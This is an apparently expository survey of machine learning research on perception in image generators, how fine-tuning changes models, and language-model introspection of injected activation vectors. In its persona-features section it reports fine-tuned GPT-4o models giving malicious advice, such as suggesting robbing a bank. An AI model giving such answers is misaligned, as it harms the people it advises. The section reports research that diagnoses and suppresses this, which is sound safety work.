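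The network's usefulness for estimating depth is a better candidate, since its training objective contained no depth values. After further training on a depth task, the small version had an average error of 4.4%, compared with 5.2% for a small DINOv3. The large version had an error of 4.2%, compared with 4.4% for a large DINOv3. But the motion labels did carry some information about depth. When a camera moves, a nearby car shifts more in the image than the wall behind it, so the edge of a motion group often marks a jump in depth.

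In detecting objects in three dimensions, the advantage held for the small network, which scored 50.8 to DINOv3's 47.2, but not for the large one, which scored 52.9 to DINOv3's 56.4. About two-thirds of the training video came from driving, as did the images in these tests, which probably helped Li and colleagues' network. The architectures also differed, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of motion.

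### Asking generators to perceive

Models that generate images or video can show what they detect by drawing it. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's video generator Veo 3 an image and a written instruction, for example to turn all edges into black outlines. They judged the results by eye on 62 tasks and measured them on seven, and on that basis claimed that Veo 3 could solve many visual tasks it was not trained for.

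On edge detection, Veo 3 scored 0.77, against 0.90 for a specialist system. Its object outlines overlapped with the correct ones by 74%, though only on 50 easy images with one to three large objects. Both Veo 3 figures use the best frame from ten videos, which a user could not pick out without knowing the answer. The service also uses a language model to rewrite instructions, so some solutions may have come from that model. Wiedemer and colleagues tested this on several reasoning tasks and found that a separate language model could not reliably solve them alone.

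*Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, September 2026) compared 20 models more systematically, including image generators, specialist systems and language models that accept images. It tested them on 500 examples from each of 11 benchmarks. Depending on the task, the generators had to paint the requested object white and everything else black, draw a depth map in shades of grey, or put a red dot on every object of a given kind. Fixed programs then converted the pictures into answers.

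The table compares Google's Nano Banana 2, the best generator on the first task, with the best specialist on each task. In reasoning segmentation, the instruction describes the object indirectly, so the model has to infer which object to segment.

| Task | Measure | Nano Banana 2 | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning segmentation | Overlap, higher is better | 70.3 | 62.5 |
| Manga | Overlap, higher is better | 55.4 | 18.0 |
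| Paintings | Overlap, higher is better | 82.5 | 75.5 |
| Named objects in ordinary photographs (RefCOCO) | Overlap, higher is better | 70.4 | 79.4 |
| Indoor depth (NYUv2) | Error, lower is better | 12.8 | 4.5 |
| Counting | Average miscount, lower is better | 7.3 | 16.7 |

Specialists stayed ahead on familiar kinds of photographs and on indoor depth, and they were much faster. The best specialist on named objects had trained on the benchmarks used in the test. On manga and paintings, the generator's training on a wider range of images seems to have mattered more. The pattern differed again for counting, where the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash miscounted by only 4.4 on average.

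Other generators did much worse. Several scored between 21 and 42 on reasoning segmentation, and some produced no usable pictures for at least one task. But a poor picture does not always mean that the model failed to detect the object. When the instructions specified a white object on a black background, GPT-Image-2's score on one set of photographs rose from 24.6 to 52.5. Other models redrew the scene, so their outlines no longer lined up with the original.

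Generators can also invent details. *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?* (Zuo, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier Google model on 14 tasks, such as restoring damaged images. Its results often looked better than those of specialist models but matched the correct images less closely, because it added plausible details that were not there.

### Vision Banana and undisclosed training data

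If an image generator's main difficulty is drawing its answers in the required form, a little training should help. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) describes Vision Banana, a version of Nano Banana Pro fine-tuned on a mix of its original image-generation data and examples of visual tasks. The model gives every answer as an ordinary picture in which colours represent objects, distances or other quantities, so one set of weights handles all the tasks.

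After fine-tuning, Vision Banana was still about as good as Nano Banana Pro at generating and editing images. It won 53.5% of direct comparisons in generation and 47.8% in editing. Its developers regard this as strong evidence that Nano Banana Pro already had the necessary representations and that fine-tuning only "unlocked" them.

The model could have kept its old ability and still gained a new one from fine-tuning. Di and colleagues' results support the developers' interpretation for segmentation, because Nano Banana Pro scored 70.2 on reasoning segmentation without fine-tuning, compared with the 79.3 reported for Vision Banana. The support is weaker for geometry. On one depth benchmark, the error was 34.9 without fine-tuning and 10.8 with it. These comparisons are rough because the instructions and test images differed. None of the generators that Di and colleagues tested could reliably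 draw which way surfaces faced, but Vision Banana can. Fine-tuning may have taught it the colour code for directions, the geometry, or both.

Even the results without fine-tuning do not establish that the ability is emergent. Google does not disclose the training data for its generators, so Di and colleagues use "zero-shot" to mean only that they did no further training themselves. The open model Qwen-Edit-2511 was trained on examples of depth estimation, according to its developers' technical report. Its depth error on indoor scenes was 5.6, far below that of the other generators, and it beat every specialist on two of the four depth benchmarks. Had the developers not disclosed this training, these results could have been mistaken for strong evidence of an emergent ability.

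Di and colleagues argue that memorised outlines are a less likely explanation for the manga result, since few training sets can contain many outlines of manga characters. But a model trained to outline objects in photographs might apply the same skill to drawings, so the result is better evidence of generalisation than of an ability that nobody trained.

Relevant examples can also enter the data by accident, as translations did in PaLM's training text. Web images include depth maps, line drawings and products cut out against white backgrounds. Veo 3 outlined objects better when Wiedemer and colleagues asked for a green background instead of a white one, with an overlap of 74% compared with 66%. They suggest that green screens in its training videos may explain the difference. If so, the training data included many examples of objects separated from their backgrounds. Training the same generator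 with and without such images, as Shao and colleagues did with mixed-language documents, would show how much its perception depends on them.

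## What fine-tuning adds and what it only brings out

Vision Banana's improvement on visual tasks after fine-tuning does not show how much of the ability was already there. Fine-tuning can strengthen a feature that pretraining produced. It can also connect such a feature to the model's prompts or outputs, so that the model shows an ability its activations already supported, which researchers call *elicitation*. Or it can build a new *circuit*, a group of components that carry out a computation together. To tell these apart, researchers have to compare the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems mostly to strengthen sensitivity to being tested, since the Olmo base models already had it.

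### Keeping track of boxes

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave language models short texts to complete. Each text placed seven objects in seven lettered boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in Box F", and ended with a phrase such as "Box F contains the". Guessing among the objects would be right 14% of the time. Fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic, an unrelated task, raised its accuracy from 66% to 82%.

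Prakash and colleagues found 72 attention heads in the original model that reproduced its full accuracy on their own. Some of these heads detect the right object's position in the list. Others pass that position to the end of the text, where a last group uses it to find the object and copy it. The researchers then kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average.

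| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | Original 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, few weights trained | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights trained | 82% | 72% |

The heads also kept their roles. When the researchers copied the outputs of the object-fetching heads from an arithmetic model into the original one, the original became as accurate as the fine-tuned model. The two models must therefore encode the information in compatible ways.

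The old heads alone account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points of accuracy that the arithmetic models gained from fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues emphasise that these heads recover 88–89% of the arithmetic models' accuracy, but the original model already had most of that accuracy. A new search of the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, including most of the original ones. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so fine-tuning extended an existing method instead of adding a new one. This finding covers only one task and one family of models.

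### Persona features

Fine-tuning can also increase an existing feature's activity in situations where it used to be low. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure computer code led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

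To find the cause, researchers at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They measured how active its 2.1 million entries were on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then added each entry's direction to the original model's activations to see which produced malicious answers.

The most effective entry, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Several of the other strong entries respond to sarcasm.

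Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, because text contains many kinds of speakers. A character who gives bad advice is more likely to produce the fine-tuning answers, so making that character's feature more active lowers the training error. But the same feature makes the model more likely to say other things such a character might say. This would explain why the damage spreads so easily, and perhaps why fewer than 150 examples of secure code removed nearly all of it.

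The feature was also a more sensitive warning sign than the model's answers. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while misaligned answers did not appear until bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code.

Wang and colleagues selected the feature by examining models that had already become misaligned, so it may not have caused the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying a persona subspace before any harmful fine-tuning and comparing interventions on it with interventions on random subspaces of the same size. The results support the view that the cause existed before the fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents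 for text related to those features. The search returned recurring stories about villains and domination, so the models had many examples of villains to learn from in pretraining, even though none were labeled.

### An ability that ordinary prompts could not reach

In these cases the feature already affected the model's output. Park, Okawa and colleagues studied an ability that existed for some time before ordinary prompts could elicit it (*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, 2024). They trained a small image generator on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for small blue ones, which were not in its training data.

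With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. The researchers also tried adding the component for "blue" to the network's internal encoding of the prompt, or exaggerating the colour values in the prompt itself. Each method worked in every run from about 6,000 steps onwards.

Adding "blue" failed earlier in training, so the intervention alone can't explain the result. The network had to learn something first. Park and colleagues also inserted the part of the finished network that encodes prompts into earlier versions. These versions could draw small blue circles from about the point in training when adding "blue" began to work. The later training had therefore mainly taught the network to connect the prompt to an ability it already had.

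A model trained on photographs of faces was a more extreme case. After two million steps, ordinary prompts still did not make it produce women wearing hats, a combination held out of training, but changing its internal representations did. All of this happened within a single training run on simple data, so it shows that hidden abilities can exist, but not how often fine-tuning reveals them in large models.

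### Reporting a change to the activations

It is harder to say what fine-tuning contributes when a language model reports that somebody has altered its activations. Ordinary training includes no such alterations. In the best-known experiment, from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey recorded Claude's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for similar requests about other words to get a vector for bread. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the vector in only some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what it was about.

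A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own answer. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The released models Lindsey tested gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

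The remaining trials failed in different ways. The model often did not report weak injections, while strong ones made it ramble about the concept. After an injection of "ocean", it once denied any injected thought and then added that the ocean was calm. The ability also depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had registered the injection.

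Base versions of the models did no better than chance, because they reported an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. This suggested that the ability came from post-training, the fine-tuning stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, but it didn't show which stage was responsible.

### The contribution of preference training

Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, repeated the experiment on open models in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). The base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and 42% of trials that didn't. The fine-tuned version reported about 39% of injections at the same strength, with no false alarms.

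To find out which stage was responsible, they tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released a version from each stage. Its first stage of post-training is *supervised fine-tuning*, which raises the probability of good example answers. The next is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. It lowers the error

−ln S(β(Δ_good − Δ_bad)),

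where Δ is the change in the natural logarithm of an answer's probability since the start of the stage, β sets the strength of the effect, and S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If β is 1 and both answers have become equally more likely, the error stays at 0.69. If the good answer gains 1 and the bad one loses 1, it falls to 0.13. What counts is the contrast between the answers.

OLMo could not distinguish altered from unaltered trials after supervised fine-tuning, but it could after DPO. Macar and colleagues then retrained the supervised version in several ways, using 5,000 pairs. The table gives the rate of reported injections minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points. A negative value means the model reported injections more often in unaltered trials than in altered ones.

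| Further training | Hits minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Good and bad answers, standard DPO | +14.4 |
| The same, without comparing to the starting model | +12.8 |
| Shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
| None (the released supervised version) | −11.5 |
| Good answers only | −13.5 |
| Bad answers only | −16.2 |
| Pairs reversed, so that bad answers win | −21.8 |

Contrast within the pairs therefore seems to be essential, while their subject hardly mattered. Training on any single domain produced some ability to tell the trials apart, and leaving out any one domain preserved it. DPO also worked when the researchers applied it directly to the base model. They do not know why contrast has this effect, and the ability is still modest, with a hit rate about 14 points above the false-alarm rate.

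### How evidence suppresses a default "no"

Macar and colleagues traced the detection in Gemma with *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate a layer's computation rather than rebuild its activations. They found two kinds of features. *Gate features*, in later layers, promote the answer "No" and are most active when the activations are unaltered. *Evidence carriers*, mostly in the layers just after the injection, become more active as the activations move in a particular direction, and they suppress the gate features.

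A simplified example shows why the model needs both. Suppose carrier A measures a push to the right and carrier B a push to the left, and the gate is 3 − A − B, with negative values set to zero:

| Push | Carrier A | Carrier B | Gate ("No") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to the left | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 to the left | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 to the right | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 to the right | 4 | 0 | 0 |

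Each carrier responds to injections in only one direction, but the gate's activation falls for injections in either direction. Gemma has hundreds of thousands of possible carriers, so the gates can respond to many different injections. Some carriers relate to the injected concept, such as geological terms for "granite", and others relate to things like interjections.

The interventions support this account, in which the model seems to report an injection mainly because its usual denial has weakened. When the researchers reset the 200 strongest gate candidates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to their suppressed values without an injection, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Removing the carriers roughly doubled the main gate's activity. By contrast, removing the features that most directly promote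 "Yes" had no clear effect.

In the base model, the main gate showed much less of this fall on either side. This is the best evidence that post-training built part of the circuit, although the carriers may well be ordinary features from pretraining that the new gates use.

The circuit that post-training built could also do much more than the model normally showed, and a little more training brought this out. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector, added to one layer on every input, using 400 concepts and the correct answers about whether an injection had occurred. On 100 other concepts, it raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept by 54.7, with no false alarms. The vector is the same whether or not there is an injection, so it cannot detect one by itself and must instead improve how the model uses components it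 already had.

### Training a model to detect injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven assistants to detect concept vectors injected into their activations. They trained on 500 concepts, with examples of injected vectors, random noise and unaltered activations, and tested on 121 new concepts. Detection in the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, rose from 7.9% to 95.5%. It named the right concept 71.2% of the time and gave no false alarms. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses a model trained this way to check that its measurements can pick up detection in a model known to have the ability.

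The model learned this sensitivity from labels that named the property, so it is not emergent. It is also narrower than the score suggests. Rivera and Africa used other methods to build vectors for the same concepts in Gemma 2 9B. The model detected 64–96% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors (a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more), but at most 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3. It was also trained to ignore random noise, so its failure to report random vectors is weak evidence of what an untrained detector would do.

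Even here, fine-tuning seems to have redirected an existing process towards the answer, as Rivera and Africa conclude. In the fine-tuned model, different injected vectors gradually turn towards a shared direction as they pass through the layers. A simple linear formula predicted the result almost as well in the original assistant (a similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.83 in the fine-tuned model), but the direction it predicted there did not trigger a report.

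Detection training reduced Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%. Detecting the injections also did not protect the models from them. When the researchers injected vectors that favoured wrong answers to factual questions, Gemma gave the wrong answer 39.6% of the time, up from 14.1% before detection training.

### Do the reports depend on the injection?

An injection might make a model more inclined to say yes to any question. In Llama 3.1 8B, this bias accounts for all of the apparent detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections raised the preference for "Yes" just as much on unrelated questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" Lindsey ran a similar check on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no such increase, so the problem may be confined to smaller models or particular settings.

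Larger models still show it to some degree. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3 235B with 821 concepts. In many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a setting where Qwen clearly said this more often about itself, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time.

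The models also often named the wrong concept. Qwen's detection rate reached 53.9% at the best layer, but its rate of correct identification never exceeded 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model could tell roughly what the vector meant, its wrong guesses should have been related to the right answer, but they were not. Correct names also came later in the response than wrong ones. When the injection stopped before the model began to answer, the detection rate barely changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual, and that the injection then makes it more likely to produce the right word as it writes.

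*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied that a concept had been injected, though its middle layers carried a clear signal that faded towards the output. Giving the model a document that argued AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its answers then carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, out of a possible 3.17. But injecting a concept can make the word for it more likely even if the model hasn't recognised the concept, so this result does not settle whether it did.

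Another possibility is that models respond to anything odd, including odd text. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the ordinary version of the test, often reported an injected thought here too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama was close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

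Singh and colleagues conclude only that these experiments fail to show introspection, not that the models lack it. They want evidence that a model represents its own representations, which a general alarm for unusual states would not provide. Such an alarm would be enough to answer the narrower question of whether a model is sensitive to changes in its activations, but it would be wrong to call it a detector of injections in particular.

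### Whether something changed, and where

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues ruled out odd text as an explanation. Each prompt contained ten labelled words. They either added a concept vector at one of the words or made no change, and the model had to answer with the label of the altered word, or "none" if there was no change. The text was the same in both cases, and only the first token of the answer counted.

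| Model | Correct position | Correct "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Random guessing would pick the right position 10% of the time. With random vectors of the same size, the models scored below 10%, so they were not just responding to the size of the change. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

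The researchers found two groups of attention heads. Resetting 32 *gate heads* in the middle layers to their normal outputs made the models answer "none" far more often. One or two *router heads* in a later layer mainly affected which position the model named. When the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' word in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3–5%.

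The gate heads also help explain why models detect some concepts more readily than others. The easier concepts changed the information available to these heads only slightly more than the harder ones did, by a factor of 1.08 to 1.22 on the main measure. But that change was better aligned with what the heads respond to, by a factor of 1.20 to 1.80.

Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found no single attention head that mattered much for detection, probably because their task was different. They followed Lindsey's method, in which the injection continues until the model answers. In Zou and colleagues' task, the change is at an earlier word, so attention has to carry the information forward.

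The division between "whether" and "where" may also resolve an apparent conflict about base models. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, OLMo 3 32B could usually name the altered sentence by the end of pretraining, while the closely related OLMo 3.1 32B failed Macar and colleagues' test until after DPO. But Rubin and colleagues always altered one of the sentences, so the model never had to decide whether anything had changed. Pretraining may therefore be enough for a model to locate a change, while preference training adds the ability to report reliably that nothing changed. Zou and colleagues studied only finished assistants, so we don't yet know whether the router heads they describe form before the gate heads.

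## When such features carry over to new tasks, data and senses

*Transfer* means applying features that a network learned for one purpose to another, with its weights frozen or only lightly fine-tuned. The network may face a new task on familiar data, as when Gong and colleagues used Whisper's frozen activations to name background sounds. It may face a new kind of data, as when image generators outlined characters in manga and paintings, or a new sense, as when a language model trained only on text has to answer questions about pictures. A new sense is the hardest case to interpret because the network cannot take in the new input on its own, and whatever researchers add to make that possible may itself supply the ability.

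### Early and late layers

Image networks trained for very different purposes tend to end up with much the same first layer, whose units respond to edges at particular angles and to blobs of colour. In the last layer of a classifier, by contrast, each unit stands for one class from the training labels. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured how features change in between in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*

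"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" (2014) split the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection at random into two sets of 500, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. It then copied the first few layers of network A into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from scratch on B. If the new network was as accurate as one trained entirely on B, the copied features were as useful for B as features learned on B.

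Cutting a network in two can itself lower its accuracy, so the experiment included a control network, made by copying the early layers of network B and training the rest on task B again. Suppose that a network trained entirely on task B is right 62% of the time, the control 59%, and the network with early layers from network A 55%. Of the 7 points lost, 3 come from the cut and 4 from features that suit task A better than task B.

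The first two layers transferred almost perfectly, the third slightly less well, and later layers clearly worse. Up to the fifth layer, most of the loss also appeared in the control, because units in neighbouring layers had come to depend on one another and training new upper layers alone could not restore this coordination. At the sixth and seventh layers, the control was nearly as accurate as the original, so most of the loss there came from specialised features.

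A random split leaves similar classes, such as different kinds of cat, on both sides. When Yosinski and colleagues instead separated man-made things from natural ones, transferring the first seven layers lowered accuracy by about 25 points, compared with 8 for the random split. These features still did better than random ones. Networks with three or more frozen random layers performed near chance, although other settings might have improved them. In the same type of network, random weights were nearly enough for comparing numbers of dots, so the value of trained features depends heavily on the new task.

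When the copied layers continued training on B, the losses disappeared, and the networks were on average 1.6% more accurate than networks trained only on B. Control networks with the same total training gained almost nothing, so the features from A helped even though B had about 645,000 images of its own.

### When random weights do as well

Several groups have trained large networks on microscope images, hoping the features will be useful for many biological tasks. In *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) compared such networks, and others trained on photographs, with networks that had random weights.

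One test used images of cells in which biologists had switched off one of 736 genes. The researchers averaged a network's activations for each gene and ranked all of the roughly 270,000 pairs of genes by similarity. They then counted how many of the pairs linked by earlier research fell in the top 5%. A random ranking would put about 5% of them there.

OpenPhenom, a network trained on microscope images, put 20% of the linked gene pairs in the top group, compared with 19% for an untrained vision transformer and 16% for simple statistics of each image's brightness, with results varying by about two points between repeats. Trained and untrained vision transformers also ranked the gene pairs in similar orders, so they seem to have relied on much the same information. The trained networks became more accurate from layer to layer on photographs, but their scores on the gene test stayed level or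 fell, another sign that their deeper features contributed little.

The random networks did nearly as well as OpenPhenom without any training, so OpenPhenom's 20%, compared with the 5% expected by chance, is little evidence that learned features transferred to a biological question. A claim of transfer has to rest on how much a trained network outperforms both an untrained one and simple statistics.

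Training can still help. Two networks trained on large private collections of microscope images achieved about 1.5 times the share of any other network in the comparison. (One of the researchers works for the company that developed these two networks and OpenPhenom.) Pretrained networks also did better overall at recognising which of eight chemical compounds had altered a cell. Every network easily recognised some of the compounds, none recognised certain others, and a few could be recognised reliably only with trained features.

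Features learned from photographs carried over to some kinds of tissue, but it is doubtful that they carried over to others. In another test, networks used images of tumours to predict how active various genes were. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured activity for the best network of each kind, and for a prediction based only on the number of cells in the image.

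| Basis of the prediction | Skin | Prostate | Colon | Kidney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Number of cells | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Network trained on photographs | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Network trained on tissue images | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Features learned from photographs were almost as useful as features learned from tissue for skin tumours, but no better than counting cells for colon tumours. The architecture, the training photographs and the type of prediction were similar in both cases, so success on one kind of data is weak evidence that the features will work on another.

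### What text contributes to vision

To answer questions about a picture, a language model needs a *vision encoder*, which is a separate network that turns the picture into activations. It also needs further training in how to use those activations. A good answer could draw on the text the model learned from, the encoder, or the further training. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) isolated the contribution of the text by changing only the text.

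They trained language models from scratch, with 340 million to 13 billion parameters, on zero to 100 billion tokens of web text. Every model then received the same encoder and the same further training on a million captioned images and 3.5 million examples of instructions, about 2 million of them with pictures. The models without text pretraining served as a baseline. Models with more text pretraining or more parameters generally gave better answers about pictures.

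The kind of text also mattered. Han and colleagues trained 16 models on one source each, such as law, food or computer code. On tasks like counting objects and judging spatial relations, the best models had learned from code, mathematics or academic writing, or from texts about art or food, which are full of visual description. When the researchers varied the proportions, performance improved until passages involving reasoning made up about 75% of the text. A little visual description was important, but adding more soon stopped helping.

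The best of 24 mixtures contained about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description. But the mixtures' average accuracy ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, and the researchers used a single random seed, so some of these differences may be noise. In a larger run with a trillion tokens, a mixture with more reasoning raised accuracy from 37.3% to 38.6%. That mixture also made the model better at predicting text, so the visual gain may be partly due to a generally better language model.

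Text seems to contribute more to reasoning about a picture than to perceiving it. Han and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with three different encoders. As the share of reasoning text rose, scores on reasoning questions improved in nearly the same way with all three, while scores on perceptual questions followed no common pattern. Perception also depended more on the later training with pictures. Removing the perceptual examples from that stage lowered scores most on tasks such as reading text and charts.

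The reasoning that carried over was still poor. Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their answers and had another language model judge the explanations. Raising the share of passages about code from 0% to 100% made the explanations more than six times as long, but the judge rated only 9.5% of them sound, up from 4.5%.

Some of the benefit of text may also come from better guessing. When the researchers trained two of their models on the questions without the pictures before the normal training, overall accuracy rose by about 0.9 points. Accuracy rose most on questions that require background knowledge, but fell on those that require reading text in images. A model can evidently answer some questions about pictures from language alone. Testing every model with and without the picture would show how much of the apparent visual knowledge comes from language.

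### Comparing how two networks arrange the same things

In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) looked for visual knowledge in language models without attaching an encoder. They gave photographs to DINOv2, which was trained only on images, and the captions to Qwen3, which was trained only on text. Units in one network have no counterparts in the other, so researchers can't compare the activations directly, but they can check whether photographs with similar activations in DINOv2 have captions with similar activations in Qwen3.

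A common measure is *nearest-neighbour agreement*. For each item, researchers find its k nearest neighbours in each network, calculate the share of neighbours the two lists have in common, and average this over all items. The table shows an invented example with five items, a single unit in each network, and k set to 1.

| Item | Activation, image network | Activation, language network | Nearest neighbour in both |
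|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 | Wolf |
| Wolf | 1 | 1 | Dog |
| Car | 10 | 2.5 | Lorry |
| Lorry | 11 | 3 | Car |
| Banana | 13 | 30 | Lorry |

All five nearest neighbours match, so the agreement is 1. If the banana were at −3 in the language network, its nearest neighbour there would be the dog, and the agreement would fall to 0.8. Unrelated networks would score 0.25 on average, because each item has four possible neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the score approaches 1 as k approaches the size of the collection. With k = 4 in this example, any two networks would agree perfectly.

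Measures of *whole-space similarity* instead compare the overall pattern of distances or similarities between items. In the example, the banana is 2 away from the lorry in the image network but 27 away in the language network. The car is 10 away from the dog in the image network but 2.5 away in the language network. Across all ten pairs of items, the correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.12, even though each item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks.

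Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3 to imagine seeing what a caption described, to imagine hearing it, or simply to respond to it. They averaged the model's activations over the 128 tokens it wrote, then used nearest-neighbour agreement to compare the result with other networks. Asking Qwen3 to imagine seeing the scene increased agreement with DINOv2 and reduced agreement with a network trained on sounds. Asking it to imagine hearing the scene had the opposite effect.

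For instance, one caption read "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a fried rice dish. After the neutral prompt, Qwen3 wrote about the dish's origin, and the caption's nearest neighbours in the collection included a species of lizard and a cultural centre. After the request to see, Qwen3 wrote about rice, omelette and sauce, and the nearest neighbours were other foods.

The descriptions had to fit the picture. Adding ten random visual words to each caption lowered the agreement, as did rewriting Qwen3's texts without sensory words. Asking the model to see did not help when it only processed the caption and wrote nothing, so the effect depends on the text that the model writes. Qwen3 has learned from text what many things look like, and it represents a visual description somewhat as an image network represents the picture. The results don't show that the caption alone produces something visual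 in the activations. The practical benefit was small. Asking a Qwen3 model to imagine seeing a captioned picture raised its overall score on 2,334 yes-or-no questions from 64.8 to 67.1.

### Are networks converging on one model of the world?

Both studies relate their results to a 2024 paper by Huh, Cheung and colleagues. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distances between things in ways that are increasingly similar to each other. It proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, much as Plato thought that a single reality lay behind appearances. Photographs and sentences record the same world, so networks that learned enough from either would arrive at the same structure, which would explain why features transfer between senses.

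Larger networks can also seem more alike for reasons that have nothing to do with the world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two, the first of which is layer width. If a layer has thousands of units and researchers compare only about a thousand items, unrelated activations partly line up by accident, and scores for whole-space similarity rise roughly in proportion to the number of units divided by the number of items. Width hardly affects nearest-neighbour agreement, because the chance level for k neighbours among n items is k/(n − 1) however wide the layer is. For 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, that is about 1%.

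Depth also makes a lucky match between two networks more likely, because researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. If each network has 12 layers, there are 144 pairs that could match by chance. With 40 layers each, there are 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling. They paired each image with the wrong caption, repeated the entire comparison, including the search for the best layers, and did this many times. The score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed becomes a threshold t, and a real score s becomes

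(s − t) / (1 − t),

or zero if s is below t. Suppose a small pair of networks scores 0.25 with a threshold of 0.125, and a large pair scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30. The large pair looks much more similar, but both corrected scores are 0.14.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Before the correction, a standard measure of whole-space similarity correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the corrected scores showed no systematic increase with model size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85, but the distances to those neighbours did not match across networks. Video models showed a similar pattern, although neighbour agreement clearly increased only for the larger ones.

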